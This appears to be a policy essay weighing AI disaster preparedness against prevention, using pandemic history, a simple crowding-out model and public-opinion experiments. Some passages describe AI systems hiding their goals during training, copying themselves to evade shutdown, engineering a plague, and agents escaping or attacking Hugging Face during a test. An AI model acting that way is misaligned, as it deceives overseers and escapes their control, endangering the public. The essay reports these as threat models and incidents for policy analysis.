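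A large exception is China's permanent ban, in February 2020, on eating most land-dwelling wild animals, though Bernstein and colleagues note loopholes for fur, medicine and pets. Ending China's wild meat trade is the most expensive item in the table, and the government ordered much of it within weeks, while it was also building hospitals and confining millions of people to their homes in the largest emergency response in its history. Enforcing the ban for decades will be harder than ordering it was.

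### Lakoff and the "next" pandemic

The American sociologist Andrew Lakoff has studied for two decades how officials came to think about outbreaks in terms of preparedness. In *The generic biothreat, or, how we became unprepared* (2008), he argues that American health and security officials had come to see infectious disease as a problem "no longer only" of prevention but also, perhaps even more, of preparedness.

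Lakoff traces many preparedness methods to the Cold War, when planners who couldn't rule out a nuclear attack wrote scenarios of one and used them to look for weaknesses in the response. In an essay for the American Social Science Research Council, written after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, he describes how emergency agencies extended this approach to floods, epidemics and terrorism. People can't necessarily avoid such events, so planners assume that they are "not a question of if, but when".

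A smallpox exercise called Dark Winter shows how the assumption works in practice. In *Unprepared*, Lakoff describes how twelve prominent Americans, most of them former officials, spent two days in June 2001 playing the president and other senior officials after a simulated attack on Oklahoma City. The designers studied 34 European smallpox outbreaks to set the rate of spread. They chose the figures from Yugoslavia in 1972 because those would produce a worsening crisis, not because they were the most likely. The players had 12 million doses of vaccine, and no decision open to them could have averted disaster. They left convinced that the country needed more vaccine and more exercises. The game began after the attack, so it gave them little reason to conclude that the country needed to prevent one.

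Keck, who studied influenza experts, writes that being prepared "means imagining that a new virus is already here". Similarly, *Crisis! How emergency preparedness logic changes global health policy* (2018) says that a promotional video by the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, the vaccine fund, presents the next epidemic as unpredictable but inevitable.

Lakoff rejects two common readings of his work, one that governments should have prepared more and the other that preparedness is a mistake. In early 2020, reporters who had seen the title of his book *Unprepared* called him for advice, and he had to explain that it was about how experts persuade everyone else that they are unprepared. In *Q&A with Andrew Lakoff, Author of Planning for the Wrong Pandemic* (Clark-Barol, 2024), he declines to say what officials should do or whom to blame. His work shows that planners took the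 outbreak as given, but not that they would otherwise have protected forests or regulated markets.

Lakoff has better evidence that preparedness for one danger displaced preparedness for another. By 2020 the American emergency stockpile held millions of doses of anthrax and smallpox vaccine but too few masks for hospital staff. Preparedness can also divert attention from ordinary social conditions. Lakoff writes in the SSRC essay that an official who asks "are we prepared?" will check evacuation plans and spare hospital beds but won't count the people without health insurance. In 2019 an index of 195 countries ranked the United States and Britain as the best prepared for a biological disaster. A few months into the pandemic, both were doing worse than South Korea, Germany and New Zealand, which the index had ranked ninth, fourteenth and thirty-fifth. Mahajan interviewed Lakoff at that time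 in *Casualties of preparedness*, and he suggested that a working welfare state may have mattered more than much of what the index measured.

### Why prevention can't do the whole job

Planners have good reason to assume that outbreaks will come. Thousands of viruses circulate among billions of animals, and no government can supervise every contact between those animals and people. Even Bernstein and colleagues, who "sharply disagree" with waiting until people get sick, accept that some spillover "will inevitably occur". The review *One Health* also says the threat is unlikely to be eliminated completely.

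The effects of prevention and containment also multiply. Suppose the chance of a severe pandemic over ten years is 20 per cent. Halving the number of spillovers would reduce it to roughly 10 per cent, and stopping half of the remaining outbreaks early would reduce it to about 5. A government that did only one would be left with 10. But the second measure removes five percentage points, compared with ten for the first, so a finance ministry that has already paid for one has less reason to pay for the other, and preparedness could displace some prevention without anyone making a mistake.

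Prevention and preparedness also share information. Investigations of patients who were already ill led to the covers on Bangladesh's sap pots. Bernstein and colleagues want a library of animal viruses partly to show where to prevent spillover and partly to speed up the development of tests and vaccines after a spillover. But information isn't enough by itself. American authorities detected bird flu in dairy cattle, but according to Sharma and colleagues, weak biosecurity on farms let it spread widely through the herds. Farmers can lose a lot of money if they report an infection, so compensating them fairly might help more than building another laboratory.

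### Where prevention worked

Malaysia had the world's first known Nipah outbreak in 1998 and 1999. It began on a large pig farm surrounded by mango trees, where bats infected pigs and pigs infected people. Malaysia killed about a million pigs and then kept fruit trees away from pig farms. It has had no known outbreak since. Prevention was manageable because the authorities knew the route, and it ran through a limited number of farms that they could inspect. Bangladesh has had a harder time with the same virus because it spreads there through palm sap, which collectors gather in thousands of villages.

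The eradication of smallpox is the greatest success of prevention. When WHO intensified its campaign in 1967, the disease still infected more than ten million people a year. The last natural case was in Somalia in October 1977, and WHO declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. The campaign cost about $300 million.

Several conditions made smallpox eradication possible. Smallpox infected only people, so it couldn't return from an animal host. An earlier campaign against yellow fever in the Americas failed partly because monkeys carry that virus. Almost everyone who caught smallpox developed a visible rash, so health workers could find cases by showing villagers a photograph, and patients rarely infected others before they felt ill. The vaccine survived tropical heat, and one dose protected people for years. The United States and the Soviet Union also cooperated throughout the campaign, despite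 the Cold War. The Soviet Union proposed the campaign in 1958 and donated more than a billion doses.

The way smallpox was eradicated makes it hard to treat prevention and response as rivals. Mass vaccination alone hadn't stopped the disease in many countries, so teams searched for patients, isolated them and vaccinated the people around them, as health workers do to contain an outbreak. By repeating this until no cases remained, they used surveillance and response to remove the hazard.

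Laboratories then became the main source of danger. In 1978 a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, died of smallpox that had probably escaped from a laboratory in her building. Over the next few years, governments destroyed or handed over their stocks until only the two official collections remained.

Donald Henderson, the American physician who led WHO's smallpox eradication campaign, spent much of his later career on preparedness. He founded the biodefence centre at Johns Hopkins University that helped to run Dark Winter. He thought a smallpox attack was unlikely but feared that undeclared stocks of the virus might exist. Eradication had also left a growing number of Americans without immunity, because the United States had stopped routine vaccination in 1972. After the September 2001 attacks, the government bought enough vaccine for the whole population.

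## Whether preparing for an AI disaster concedes that it will happen

Critics can object that if governments plan for an AI disaster that a few companies could avoid causing, they may help persuade everyone that it is unavoidable. This objection hardly applies to pandemics, but almost all the danger from frontier AI comes from human choices, because the systems exist only if companies build them. The same was true of smallpox after it disappeared from nature, when the remaining danger came from people who had chosen to keep the virus. The writers whose arguments support the objection mostly want to halt or ban the most advanced AI, and they usually criticize talk of inevitability rather than emergency planning itself.

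### A hazard that companies build

A government can order a company not to train an AI model, but it has no such control over whether a virus mutates. In *On Inevitability*, Borretti counts only two companies that are really at the frontier, both in the same city, and notes that they must spend hundreds of billions of dollars to advance it slightly. Two is a low count, but a more generous list would still be short.

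Borretti also objects to calling AI inevitable without giving a date. He notes that the certainty of dying eventually is no reason to die today. He suggests "5-inevitable" for something bound to happen within five years and "10-inevitable" for something bound to happen within ten.

Legislators can write a ban on AI development because the makers are known, whereas nobody could write a similar ban against influenza. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to prohibit AI systems that could exceed human cognitive abilities. According to Common Dreams, it would also pause advanced AI development until a new regulator had set safety rules. Companies that broke the ban would have to shut down, and individual developers could go to prison for 20 years. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, a public appeal, also calls for a prohibition on developing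 superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that the work would be safe and strong public support for it.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepts the premise but doesn't want a ban. He thinks the risk depends on what developers and governments do, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster.

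### Choice presented as fate

If officials used the health planners' phrase "when, not if" about AI, they would obscure the fact that people decide whether to build it. According to Obsolete's *Human Level AI Is Not Inevitable*, when people ask whether anyone should build a technology that might kill everyone, the most common reply is that AI as capable as people is too useful not to build, and that someone less responsible will build it if the present companies don't. *AI Is Not Inevitable*, an essay in favour of stopping AI, predicts that this will eventually be the only argument left against stopping.

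A government leaflet about AI emergencies could make a disaster seem inevitable without using the word. It would tell people what to do once a system had escaped, and probably wouldn't mention who had decided to build it.

Critics also fear that preparedness shifts work and costs from developers to everyone else. Some of the best evidence for this comes from two opponents of strict limits on AI companies, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they argue for resilience, the capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. They want better computer defences for schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses, and count it as an advantage that resilience "does not impose costs on AI companies". A hospital that never bought an AI model would therefore pay for protection against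 people who misuse one.

Kapoor and Narayanan also write that dangerous capabilities will "inevitably" become widely available. They expect good defences to prevent much of the harm, so they don't mean that disaster is inevitable. But a reader who accepts that the capabilities will spread anyway has less reason to ask a company to withhold them.

### Disasters with nobody left to respond

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think a superintelligent system might leave nobody able to carry out an emergency plan. They told The Spectator that the system could copy itself everywhere so that nobody could switch it off, or pay a laboratory to make a plague that only the system could cure. They want people to stop before building such a system.

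Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* describes a slower route to the same result. An AI system could behave well in training and hide its real goal until AI systems were collectively powerful enough to "defeat any human response". The paper defines an existential catastrophe as one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, so an event doesn't count if humanity ever recovers, even after thousands of years.

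By that definition, a recovery plan is worthless after an existential catastrophe, though it may keep a lesser disaster from becoming one. Shulman and Thornley suggest refuges to help civilisation recover. A refuge might work after a nuclear war or a pandemic, but it would be much less promising against a hostile AI system that could look for survivors.

Yudkowsky and Soares support some preparedness measures. On their book's website, *Can a technology really be stopped?* recommends putting kill switches in chips and setting up procedures for shutting down data centres, because these are cheap and might help in marginal cases. But they don't think such measures solve the problem, because there may be no smaller accidents to serve as a warning, and people may respond badly to any that occur.

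### Why planners still want a plan

The simplest reply is that prevention can fail. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue for reducing the harm from AI capabilities without changing which ones exist or how far they have spread. They compare this to climate policy, where governments cut emissions and also adapt to the warming that still happens. They cite an OECD estimate that adaptation receives 27 per cent of climate finance, so it hasn't taken over the budget.

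Adaptation means avoiding a harmful use of AI, defending against it and remedying the damage. For example, a criminal might use AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into giving away access to secret files. The company can hide its employees' contact details so that fewer emails arrive. It can train staff to recognise the emails and limit who can open the files. It can also plant false documents so that whoever buys the stolen files can't rely on them.

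Bernardi and colleagues doubt that governments can keep controlling who builds a given capability. Training GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of the cost. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained a total of 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 had required. Users can also remove some safeguards cheaply, and thieves can steal models.

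This is compatible with Borretti's list of two companies because the two claims are about different things. Building a model more capable than any that exists is expensive, while reproducing last year's best models keeps getting cheaper. Governments could therefore probably stop the next big advance, at least for a while, by acting on a few companies. Withdrawing a capability that dozens of organisations already had would be much harder. Preparing therefore concedes very little when the capabilities have already spread, but it could concede a great deal when nobody has built the system yet.

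Bernardi and colleagues also apply their method to loss of control, but choose a gradual version in which institutions hand more and more decisions to AI because it seems efficient. Governments could restrict automation in important jobs, require human approval, and remove AI systems that decide badly. These remedies work only if people can still remove the systems. The researchers acknowledge that adaptation might come too late if a risk causes permanent damage when left unchecked even briefly.

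In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan propose resilience as "the overarching approach to catastrophic risks" and warn that drastic measures against superintelligence could make things worse. They call restrictions on AI brittle because such restrictions depend on a single chokepoint. One cheaper training method could defeat the restrictions, and a society without other defences would then suffer more.

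They support this with the history of cybersecurity. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find software flaws far faster than people can. Defenders used the same tools and had better access to their own systems, so security improved without a ban. During the rough transition, teenagers briefly brought down leading shopping sites. To guard against biological attacks, they would screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which helps whether or not the attacker uses AI.

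The argument works fairly well for misuse but much less well for loss of control. One objection to restricting AI companies is that the burden falls on firms that aren't directly responsible for the harm. But in the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents did the damage during OpenAI's own test, so a restriction on such tests would fall on the company that created the danger. Better defences at Hugging Face might have kept the agents out, but a much more capable system would have had many other targets.

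Advocates of crisis planning answer that a plan can include the power to stop the developer. Mengesha and colleagues list a mandated shutdown among the legal powers a government might need, and want governments to verify and enforce the safety thresholds that companies set for themselves. Wasil and colleagues similarly propose red lines that would activate emergency plans. If a red line applies to test results, officials could use it to stop a project before anyone loses control of it.

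Nuclear power shows how a preparedness rule can work as prevention. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American regulators required a workable emergency plan before a nuclear plant could run at full power. In 1983 Suffolk County, on Long Island, decided that nobody could safely evacuate the area around the new Shoreham plant, and refused to adopt a plan. Federal regulators licensed the plant in 1989, but its owner had already agreed with the state to close it, and it never sold power commercially.

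An AI law could similarly forbid companies from training a system until they show they can find and shut down every escaped copy. If no company could show this, nobody could lawfully build the system. The law could also make developers pay for the planning, as American nuclear operators do through federal fees, so preparedness need not shift the burden to the public.

### How much crowding out would cancel the benefit

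A small model, with numbers invented for illustration, shows how much preparedness could weaken prevention before it did more harm than good. The expected loss from one type of disaster is set at 1 if nobody does anything. Prevention removes a share q of the risk. If the disaster happens anyway, response reduces the loss by a share r. Talking about preparedness lowers q by d, because officials and voters lose some interest in prevention.

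Expected loss with prevention alone = 1 − q

Expected loss with both = (1 − q + d)(1 − r)

Preparedness helps if the second loss is smaller than the first, which is true when:

d < (1 − q)r ÷ (1 − r)

Suppose prevention would halve the risk (q = 0.5) and response would avert a fifth of the loss (r = 0.2). The limit is then 0.5 × 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.125. Preparedness would still be worth having unless it weakened prevention so much that the risk fell by less than 37.5 per cent instead of 50 per cent.

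If response could prevent only 1 per cent of the loss, the limit on d would be 0.5 × 0.01 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.005. A fall in prevention from 50 to 49.5 per cent would cancel the whole benefit. The table gives the limit for other values.

| Risk that prevention removes (q) | Limit on d if response saves 20% | Limit on d if response saves 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 | 0.008 |
| 50% | 0.125 | 0.005 |
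| 80% | 0.05 | 0.002 |

When q and r are both 20 per cent, the limit equals q, so the public would be no better or worse off if preparedness destroyed prevention completely. If r is larger than q, preparedness always helps. This may be true of deepfake fraud, since the tools are already widely available and banks can still block payments. For a takeover from which nobody recovers, r is close to zero, so almost any loss of prevention would make the public worse off.

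Governments usually talk about AI emergencies in general, so the same message affects both recoverable and unrecoverable disasters. If each kind made up half of the expected loss, the average r would be 0.105, and with q = 0.5 the limit would be about 0.06. If unrecoverable disasters made up 99 per cent of the loss, the limit would be about 0.006. Two officials who agree about how well prevention and response work could therefore still disagree about preparedness if one gives much more weight to extinction.

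The model also allows d to be negative. A minister who takes part in an exercise and finds that nobody can stop an escaped AI model may become keener to prevent an escape. A plan that includes the power to halt training also directly strengthens prevention. For unrecoverable disasters, raising q in this way is nearly the only thing preparedness can do, so a plan should include that power and a public message should mention it. Nobody knows the value of d for AI policy, and experiments on preparedness messages measure opinions rather than government action.

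### The pauses of 2026

Calls to slow AI development grew louder in the second half of 2026, while governments were discussing AI emergencies a great deal. If preparedness strongly crowded out prevention, those months would have been a likely time to see it.

In August, Siegler's *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026) compared the industry to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down behind a safety car. He noted that no formal agreement required the companies to slow down. In September, Amodei openly argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough, and that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that prevention could keep up. According to Common Dreams, he feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet.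 The leaders of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed his essay or its main idea.

*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an agent escaped that September. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model from November until at least January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

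Anthropic is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. After training any model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model to improve later ones. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, and UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from competitors and investors.

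OpenAI's leaders published their own statement the same day. They proposed limiting how far superintelligence could exceed human intelligence and raising that limit as safety techniques improved. Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) quotes the company as saying it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future.

These steps are a mild form of prevention at the source. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic's smaller research projects continue, and the company decides for itself when to resume. The same model can also still be built after a delay, perhaps more safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that careful work can reduce the danger to an acceptable level while the race continues.

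The proposed laws combine prevention and preparedness. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei wants companies to report serious incidents, and wants regulators to be able to block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable. A Senate bill described by Common Dreams would also let the government block the release of unsafe models.

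This evidence counts against severe crowding out but can't rule out a small effect. The Hugging Face attack probably increased interest in both prevention and preparedness, which could hide some competition between them. A few months of essays and pauses are also too little evidence to detect a fall of half a percentage point in the effect of prevention, yet in the model a fall of that size would be enough to matter for an unrecoverable disaster.

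Some people also seem to treat preparedness as a substitute for prevention. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend resilience largely in place of restrictions on AI companies. The September call from Finland and Norway may be a weaker sign of this view, since it asked for incident reports but not a pause.

The people who resisted a slowdown mostly gave reasons other than a belief that the government had a good emergency plan. Trump said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and the companies worried about their rivals. According to Diario TI, Amodei rules out a complete halt as neither workable nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not develop the technology first. This is a version of the claim that someone else will build it anyway, even though he insists that the risks of AI are a matter of choice.

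## Experiments on preparedness messages and support for prevention

If planning for an AI disaster makes people think it will happen anyway, people who hear about the plans should support prevention less than people who don't. Researchers could test this fairly easily by randomly assigning people to see a message about AI emergency plans, a message about keeping companies from building dangerous systems, or no message, then asking everyone the same questions about limits on AI companies. No such experiment on AI has come to light. The nearest evidence comes from tests of other AI messages and from climate and health research, where the worry that preparedness weakens support for prevention is much older.

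A preparedness message could have three separate effects, which people often conflate. Someone who reads a leaflet about escaped AI systems may come to think that an escape is more likely. The leaflet may also raise or lower her support for limits on AI companies, since she may become frightened and demand prevention, or become resigned and give up on it. Finally, a minister with a fixed budget may fund a response team instead of inspectors, whatever voters think. Most experiments measure beliefs or policy support, and very few involve officials.

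### What AI experiments have measured

The largest AI experiments tested the related fear that talk of human extinction makes people care less about present harms such as bias and lost jobs. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments run in 2024 with a total of 10,800 people, mostly American and some British. Participants were randomly assigned to read five headlines about extinction, present harms or AI's benefits, or to a control group that read none.

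The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, they lowered people's estimates of how much those harms would matter by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That drop was not quite statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests, and it did not appear in the larger third experiment.

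People can evidently develop a new fear without losing an old one. This is only weak evidence against crowding out, because prevention and preparedness compete for money and fears don't. The second experiment also measured support for AI policies, but the main article doesn't report the results.

A study by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang comes closer to testing a claim of inevitability. In March 2024 they told random groups among 2,440 American adults that AI able to replace many workers would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a control group no date. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the dates made people slightly more worried about losing work to automation but barely changed their policy preferences. Only the 2060 date significantly raised worry on its own, perhaps because people found it more believable. The experiment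 can't show the effect of a claim of inevitability, because it varied the date and never told anyone that people could stop AI from arriving.

Reassurance seems to have a clearer effect. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed positive messages about AI's effect on the environment to some of a representative sample of 2,142 Americans. The messages made people more optimistic and lowered their support for regulation. Energy use is a very different issue from loss of control, but the result suggests that a reassuring message about preparedness could lower support for prevention. An experiment could easily mislead if it tested only the reassuring message that the government has a plan, or only the alarming message that it has none.

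There also seems to be no randomised test of the comparison with pandemics. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey at a Harvard book talk, used the comparison in a question but didn't test its effect. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examined objections to the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, which ranks AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Some respondents disliked this ranking, and one wrote that AI "is nothing compared to wars or pandemics". Rethink Priorities warns that such comparisons might provoke a backlash, but adds that people who reject the ranking might still support action on AI. These were written comments, so they can't show whether the comparison itself lowered anyone's support.

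### Learning about climate adaptation

In climate policy, the counterpart of prevention is cutting emissions, which researchers call "mitigation". For years, many environmentalists avoided talking about adapting to warming because they feared it would weaken the effort to cut emissions.

The first experiments didn't support them. In *Considering local adaptation increases willingness to mitigate*, Evans, Milfont and Lawrence (2014) asked one of two groups about adapting to sea-level rise in their own area. The people in that group were more willing to cut their own emissions, for example by flying less, whether or not they firmly believed in climate change. The evidence that they also supported mitigation more generally was weaker.

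In *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?*, Carrico, Truelove and colleagues (2015) gave participants different versions of a news article about an irrigation technology, which described it as a way to save water, a way to cut emissions, or protection against drought. Political moderates who read the drought version gave climate change a higher priority and were keener to subsidise the technology. A second experiment, about reducing air conditioning in public buildings, did not reproduce this result. Neither experiment showed that adaptation news lowered support for mitigation.

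In the summer of 2014, 800 British people each read a text about either cutting emissions (mitigation) or adapting to climate change, with either individuals or the government taking the action. On average, people who read the adaptation and mitigation texts did not differ in belief in climate change, willingness to act or support for mitigation policies. Among people who were initially unconcerned, however, those who read the adaptation text expressed more belief and more support for cutting emissions than those who read the mitigation text. Concerned people tended to show the opposite pattern. These differences were small compared with the effect of people's earlier opinions, and because everyone read one text or the other, the experiment could not establish whether either text raised or lowered support.

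These results count against a large loss of support, but experiments of this size could miss a small one. Suppose about half the public supports a preventive policy, and researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall at the usual level of statistical significance. The number of people they need is roughly:

people in each group = 3.92 ÷ (fall in support)²

| True fall in support | People needed in each group |
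|---|---|
| 12.5 percentage points | 250 |
| 5 points | 1,570 |
| 1 point | 39,200 |
| 0.5 points | 156,800 |

The British experiment had about 400 people for each kind of text, so it would usually have detected a fall in support from 50 to 40 per cent but missed one from 50 to 47. In the earlier example of crowding out, a loss of 12.5 points cancelled the benefit of preparing for a disaster that people could partly contain, and a loss of half a point was enough for a disaster that left almost nothing to save. Support for a policy isn't the same as the risk it removes, but if both fell by the same amount, ordinary survey experiments could detect the larger loss and would almost never detect the smaller one.

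Supporters of preparedness can also cite the surveys in *Hand in hand*, which found that Europeans willing to cut emissions were also willing to prepare for climate change (samples of 616 and 309 people). Worry about climate change probably explains both, and the surveys don't show that either kind of support increases the other.

The climate results may not transfer well to AI, partly because most people have seen a flood or a heatwave and nobody has lived through a lasting loss of control. One explanation for Evans and colleagues' result is that thinking about local sea-level rise made the danger feel close, but this is uncertain even in climate research. *Proximising climate change reconsidered* argues that closeness should affect what people act on, not whether they act. *Local is not always better* (Schoenefeld and McCauley, 2016) found in an experiment with 99 Americans that the effect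 of local or global information depended on people's values.

AI campaigners could try to simulate the missing experience. *The As-If Machine* (2026) tested a tool that uses AI to help people write scenarios about their own lives, and reports that this makes distant policy risks feel closer. Each experiment compared the tool with a single fixed story, and the experiments couldn't establish that the feeling of closeness caused the change in people's views. The tool could presumably make imaginary dangers vivid too.

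Voters also have less reason to treat preparedness as a substitute for prevention with AI than with climate change. Cutting emissions can mean more expensive fuel and fewer flights, so an ordinary person may welcome an excuse to avoid it. Restraining a few AI companies would take away little that most voters would notice right away. Many already want more regulation. The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI* reports a survey in which 65 per cent of Americans said their government had done too little to regulate AI and 8 per cent said too much. But people who want more regulation may not support a ban on superintelligence.

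### Geoengineering and the promise of a fix

Geoengineering means deliberately altering the climate, for example by spraying reflective particles high in the atmosphere to cool the planet. It's a closer match to an AI kill switch than flood defences are, because both seem to let people continue a dangerous activity while avoiding the harm. Critics have long worried that governments and voters would use geoengineering as a reason to keep burning coal.

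In 2016 Christine Merk and two colleagues published an experiment with more than 650 people in Germany. The researchers told some participants about spraying particles into the atmosphere to cool the planet, then let all of them spend money on offsetting carbon emissions. Those who had heard about the spraying offset more, apparently because the idea alarmed them. This is better evidence than answers to an opinion question, because participants could have kept the money they spent.

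Victoria Campbell-Arvai and colleagues (2017) found a different effect for less frightening technologies. They gave 984 American adults information about removing carbon dioxide from the air. Reading about machines that do this made climate change seem less threatening, and people who felt less threatened supported mitigation less. Reading about planting forests didn't have this effect. In some groups, other reactions to the information partly offset the drop in support.

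Kaitlin Raimi and colleagues (2019) varied the description of geoengineering instead of the technology. When they presented it as a major solution, people worried less about climate change and supported mitigation less. Presenting it as disastrous also reduced support for mitigation, which is harder to reconcile with the German result. Describing it as a small part of the answer had the smallest negative effect.

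These experiments suggest that support for prevention depends more on what people are told a preparedness measure will achieve than on whether the measure is mentioned. A campaign that presented resilience as the main answer to catastrophic AI, as Kapoor and Narayanan do, would be more likely to reduce support for prevention than a leaflet stating that emergency plans would help only in some cases. But a similar message about AI could have a larger or smaller effect, because many Americans had already taken a political side on climate change and fewer have done so on AI.

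### Whether protection makes people careless

Health researchers call the tendency to take more risks when protected "risk compensation". The usual example is a driver who drives faster when wearing a seat belt. The evidence for this effect is mixed across different kinds of protection.

Parents and politicians feared that vaccinating girls against HPV, a sexually transmitted virus that can cause cancer, would encourage them to have riskier sex. A 2016 review of 20 studies, led by Monica Kasting, found no sign that it did. During COVID-19, some officials worried that people in masks would stop washing their hands. Eleanor Mantzari and colleagues looked at six earlier mask trials, covering more than 2,000 households, and found that wearing masks hadn't reduced hand washing in any of them. But none of the trials was designed to test for this kind of effect, known as risk compensation.

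Drugs that prevent HIV infection are the best counterexample. In a 2018 review led by Michael Traeger, most studies of gay and bisexual men who took these drugs found some increase in sex without condoms. Some infections that the drugs don't prevent also became more common, though part of that increase may be because people on the drugs are tested more often at regular check-ups. The drugs still greatly reduce the chance of catching HIV when people take them properly, so the change in behaviour cancels only part of the benefit.

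One possible reason for the difference is that men taking the drugs knew they had strong protection against a specific danger, and giving up condoms had an immediate benefit. A teenager who had an injection years ago may rarely think about it.

All this research concerns people who take the risk themselves and are also the ones protected. With AI, a hospital might install better defences while a developer decided how dangerous a model to train. Total risk could then rise even if the hospital stayed just as cautious. The relevant risk compensation would be a company training or releasing a model sooner because it expected somebody else to contain the damage. That is closer to the problem insurers face when a customer stops locking the door because theft is covered, and the health reviews can't rule it out.

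### When people think nothing will help

Some of the best evidence for the critics' worry comes from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Jesper Akesson and colleagues studied 3,610 people in the United States and Britain, and showed random groups either the high or the low end of experts' estimates of how infectious the virus was. People who believed the virus was more infectious were less willing to keep their distance from others. The researchers called this a fatalism effect, in which people see little reason to stay home if they expect to catch the disease whatever they do.

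The claim that someone else will build superintelligence anyway could have the same effect, perhaps more strongly, because it makes a national ban look like a pointless sacrifice. *When the future feels foreclosed* (Siebold, Witschas and Mühlhoff, 2026) uses the term "AI resignation" for young people's experience of AI as an inevitable force that takes away their power over the future. The paper describes the feeling well, but it can't show that messages about inevitability caused it, let alone that emergency plans did.

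Alarming messages tend to persuade people rather than make them give up. Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) pooled results from 127 papers on messages that use fear, with about 27,000 participants. The messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, a fairly small effect. They worked better when they also described an effective action people could take. The team found no conditions in which the messages reliably backfired.

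Most of those messages recommended something a person could do alone, such as getting a vaccine or a medical test. A citizen acting alone can't stop an AI company from training a model, so effective action has to be political. An emergency leaflet that tells families to store water gives them something to do after an AI disaster but no way to help prevent one. If the leaflet also said that Parliament was about to vote on letting a regulator halt dangerous training, readers would at least have a preventive measure to support.

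Campaigners have also tried to counter fatalism by explaining that people make and control AI. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports that after reading that AI isn't conscious, interviewees and focus groups stopped describing it as an outside force taking over society and began to describe it as a technology humans can control. FrameWorks Institute's *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes six focus groups of six people and three surveys with 7,867 American adults in total. The evidence for this shift comes from the interviews and focus groups, not the surveys.

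This success could be a problem for people worried about loss of control. The message also made existential fears less prominent, which the institute considers an advantage because it wants people to concentrate on bias and unfair treatment. But readers who conclude that humans are already in control may see no need for a law to ensure it. An experiment on AI fatalism would therefore have to measure support for particular limits on AI, because a greater sense of control could raise or lower that support.

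Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which of 18 messages would most move them to act, for instance by signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk came last. The team, who work at advocacy and communications groups, attribute this partly to people's reluctance to think about death. But respondents chose the most and least compelling of four messages at a time, so a message about existential risk could rank last and still make some people more likely to act than no message would.

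### What officials choose

Public opinion may have only a weak effect on what governments do about AI. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that political elites and institutions mostly determine policy when voters rank an issue low, and that voters rank AI below war, climate change and unemployment. A message that didn't change public support for prevention could still matter if it persuaded a few senior officials.

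Observational evidence suggests that some officials already doubt prevention. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, where industry witnesses often treated AI's progress as unavoidable. An Nvidia executive told senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". Senator Richard Blumenthal knew that several experts wanted a pause but said, "I don't think it's going to happen." In 2025 he still co-sponsored the AI Risk Evaluation Act, which would make developers submit advanced systems for testing, so his doubts seem to have narrowed the kinds of prevention he would consider rather than ended his support for it.

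The experiments that most resemble an official's choice concern a carbon tax. In six experiments published in 2019, David Hagmann and colleagues offered some people the tax alongside an easier policy that would sign households up for green electricity unless they opted out. Support for the tax fell when the easier policy was also available, including in an experiment with people involved in policymaking. The researchers think the easier policy gave people false hope of solving the problem without much cost. The effect disappeared when they made the tax seem less costly and explained how little the easier policy would achieve.

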